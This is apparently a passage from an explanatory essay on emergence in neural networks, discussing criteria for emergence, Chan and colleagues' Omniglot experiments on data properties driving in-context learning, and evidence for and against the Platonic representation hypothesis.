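| Scaling | Adding more parts produces a new internal organization with a simpler description | In an image-type network, the statistics of the weights changed form at the size where the test loss peaked |
| Criticality | The system reorganizes rapidly, as in a phase transition | Test scores jump, but the scoring may cause this, and a model's "scale" combines many quantities |
| Compression | The system uses compressed internal representations to work better | A model trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello formed a representation of the board |
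| Novel bases | The system finds a new internal "alphabet" for describing regularities | Researchers know little about this in language models |
| Generalization | Abilities gained on one task help with others | Language models can extend some numerical series, but memorization is hard to rule out elsewhere |

The first row refers to work by Guth and Ménard on double descent, in which a network's test loss falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. Double descent alone is not evidence of emergence, because ordinary linear regression can show it too. Krakauer and colleagues find the case persuasive because the weights changed at the same time.

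They are more cautious about Othello. Another study described the model's internal board as a large "bag of heuristics", which would make it less compressed than it first seemed. They also think there is only weak evidence that the model uses this board to choose legal moves.

Better test scores alone would therefore not convince them. They want researchers to identify a few internal variables that explain a new ability and show that these variables predict the model's behaviour without reference to individual weights. As a candidate, they mention Chen and colleagues' study of BERT, in which the loss fell sharply as the model acquired a new syntactic structure.

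The modular addition network arguably meets this standard better than any example in the table, since its waves are a new way to represent numbers and a short formula predicts its scores. But meeting the standard isn't evidence of self-organization. Krakauer and colleagues note that every engineered system has to screen off microscopic detail, and a pocket calculator does so without having organized itself.

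### Varying the data

One way to find the source of some order is to change one ingredient and keep the others the same. Von Foerster imagined a box of small cubes with magnets on their faces, floating among tiny glass pebbles. If every face has its north pole outward, the cubes repel one another, and shaking the box produces nothing of interest. If the three faces around one corner have the opposite polarity to the other three, the same shaking makes the cubes join into an elaborate structure. The shaking is necessary, but the pattern of magnets explains the different results because the shaking is the same in both cases.

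In-context learning is a good capability to test this way because GPT-3 acquired it even though nobody designed the training to produce it. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked whether it came from the transformer's design or from the data. They trained small transformers on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight characters with their labels, then a ninth character for the network to label.

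Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could succeed by memorizing the labels. In some sequences, which Chan and colleagues called "bursty", the ninth character had also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could instead copy its label from earlier in the sequence. A second character also appeared three times, so always choosing the most common label wouldn't work.

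Chan and colleagues then gave the networks two tests. One used two unfamiliar characters, randomly labelled 0 and 1 and shown four times each, so the networks could find the right label only by looking back through the sequence. The other used familiar characters that hadn't appeared earlier in the sequence, so the networks had to rely on memory.

Several changes to the data strengthened in-context learning:

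- **Burstiness.** Networks that saw more bursty sequences became better at looking back and worse at remembering.
- **More characters.** Going from 100 to 1,600 characters, each correspondingly rarer, had the same effect. Burstiness wasn't enough without many characters.
- **Changing labels.** In-context learning improved when a character could have different labels in different sequences but kept one label within each sequence.
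- **More variation.** It also tended to improve when each character appeared in many people's handwriting, which surprised the researchers. The variation made the task harder, but it hurt memorization more.

Natural language has similar properties. A rare name tends to occur several times in one article and then not again for a long time, and many words change meaning with their context. Language also has a few very common words and a huge number of rare ones. When Chan and colleagues made some characters much more common than others, a single network could do well at both remembering the common characters and using the context for new ones. The balance was best when character frequencies were about as unequal as word frequencies in many languages.

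But recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, didn't develop in-context learning from the same data, even with as many parameters as the transformers. So the ability depends on both the data and the design, as von Foerster's structure depended on both the shaking and the magnets.

If the boundary is drawn around the weights and optimizer, an important cause of in-context learning is therefore outside the system. But the network had to form the mechanism for looking back itself. No sequence contained instructions for it, so the training data didn't act as a template in the way that the termite queen does for her chamber. The training signal did reward looking back whenever a sequence was bursty, so in language models the ability was rewarded even though nobody planned it. The experiment used small networks and hand-built sequences, and it doesn't establish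 how much each property of real text contributes.

The opposite experiment keeps the data similar and varies the network. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that different models represent the world more similarly as they improve. They compared which items each model represents as close neighbours, and found that better language models matched vision models more closely. If representations converge across different designs and seeds, their common structure probably comes from something outside the weights, such as the world that both text and images describe.

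The highest agreement score between language and vision models was only about 0.16, where 1 means identical neighbours, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported that common similarity scores also rise simply because networks get wider or deeper. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but some agreement about close neighbours remained.

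Models can also develop similar representations for reasons unrelated to the world. Most of them are transformers, and their developers copy one another's methods. A different design can learn something else from the same data, as Chan and colleagues' recurrent networks did. A stronger test of convergence would include more models with unusual designs and change the structure of the data to see whether the shared representation changes with it.
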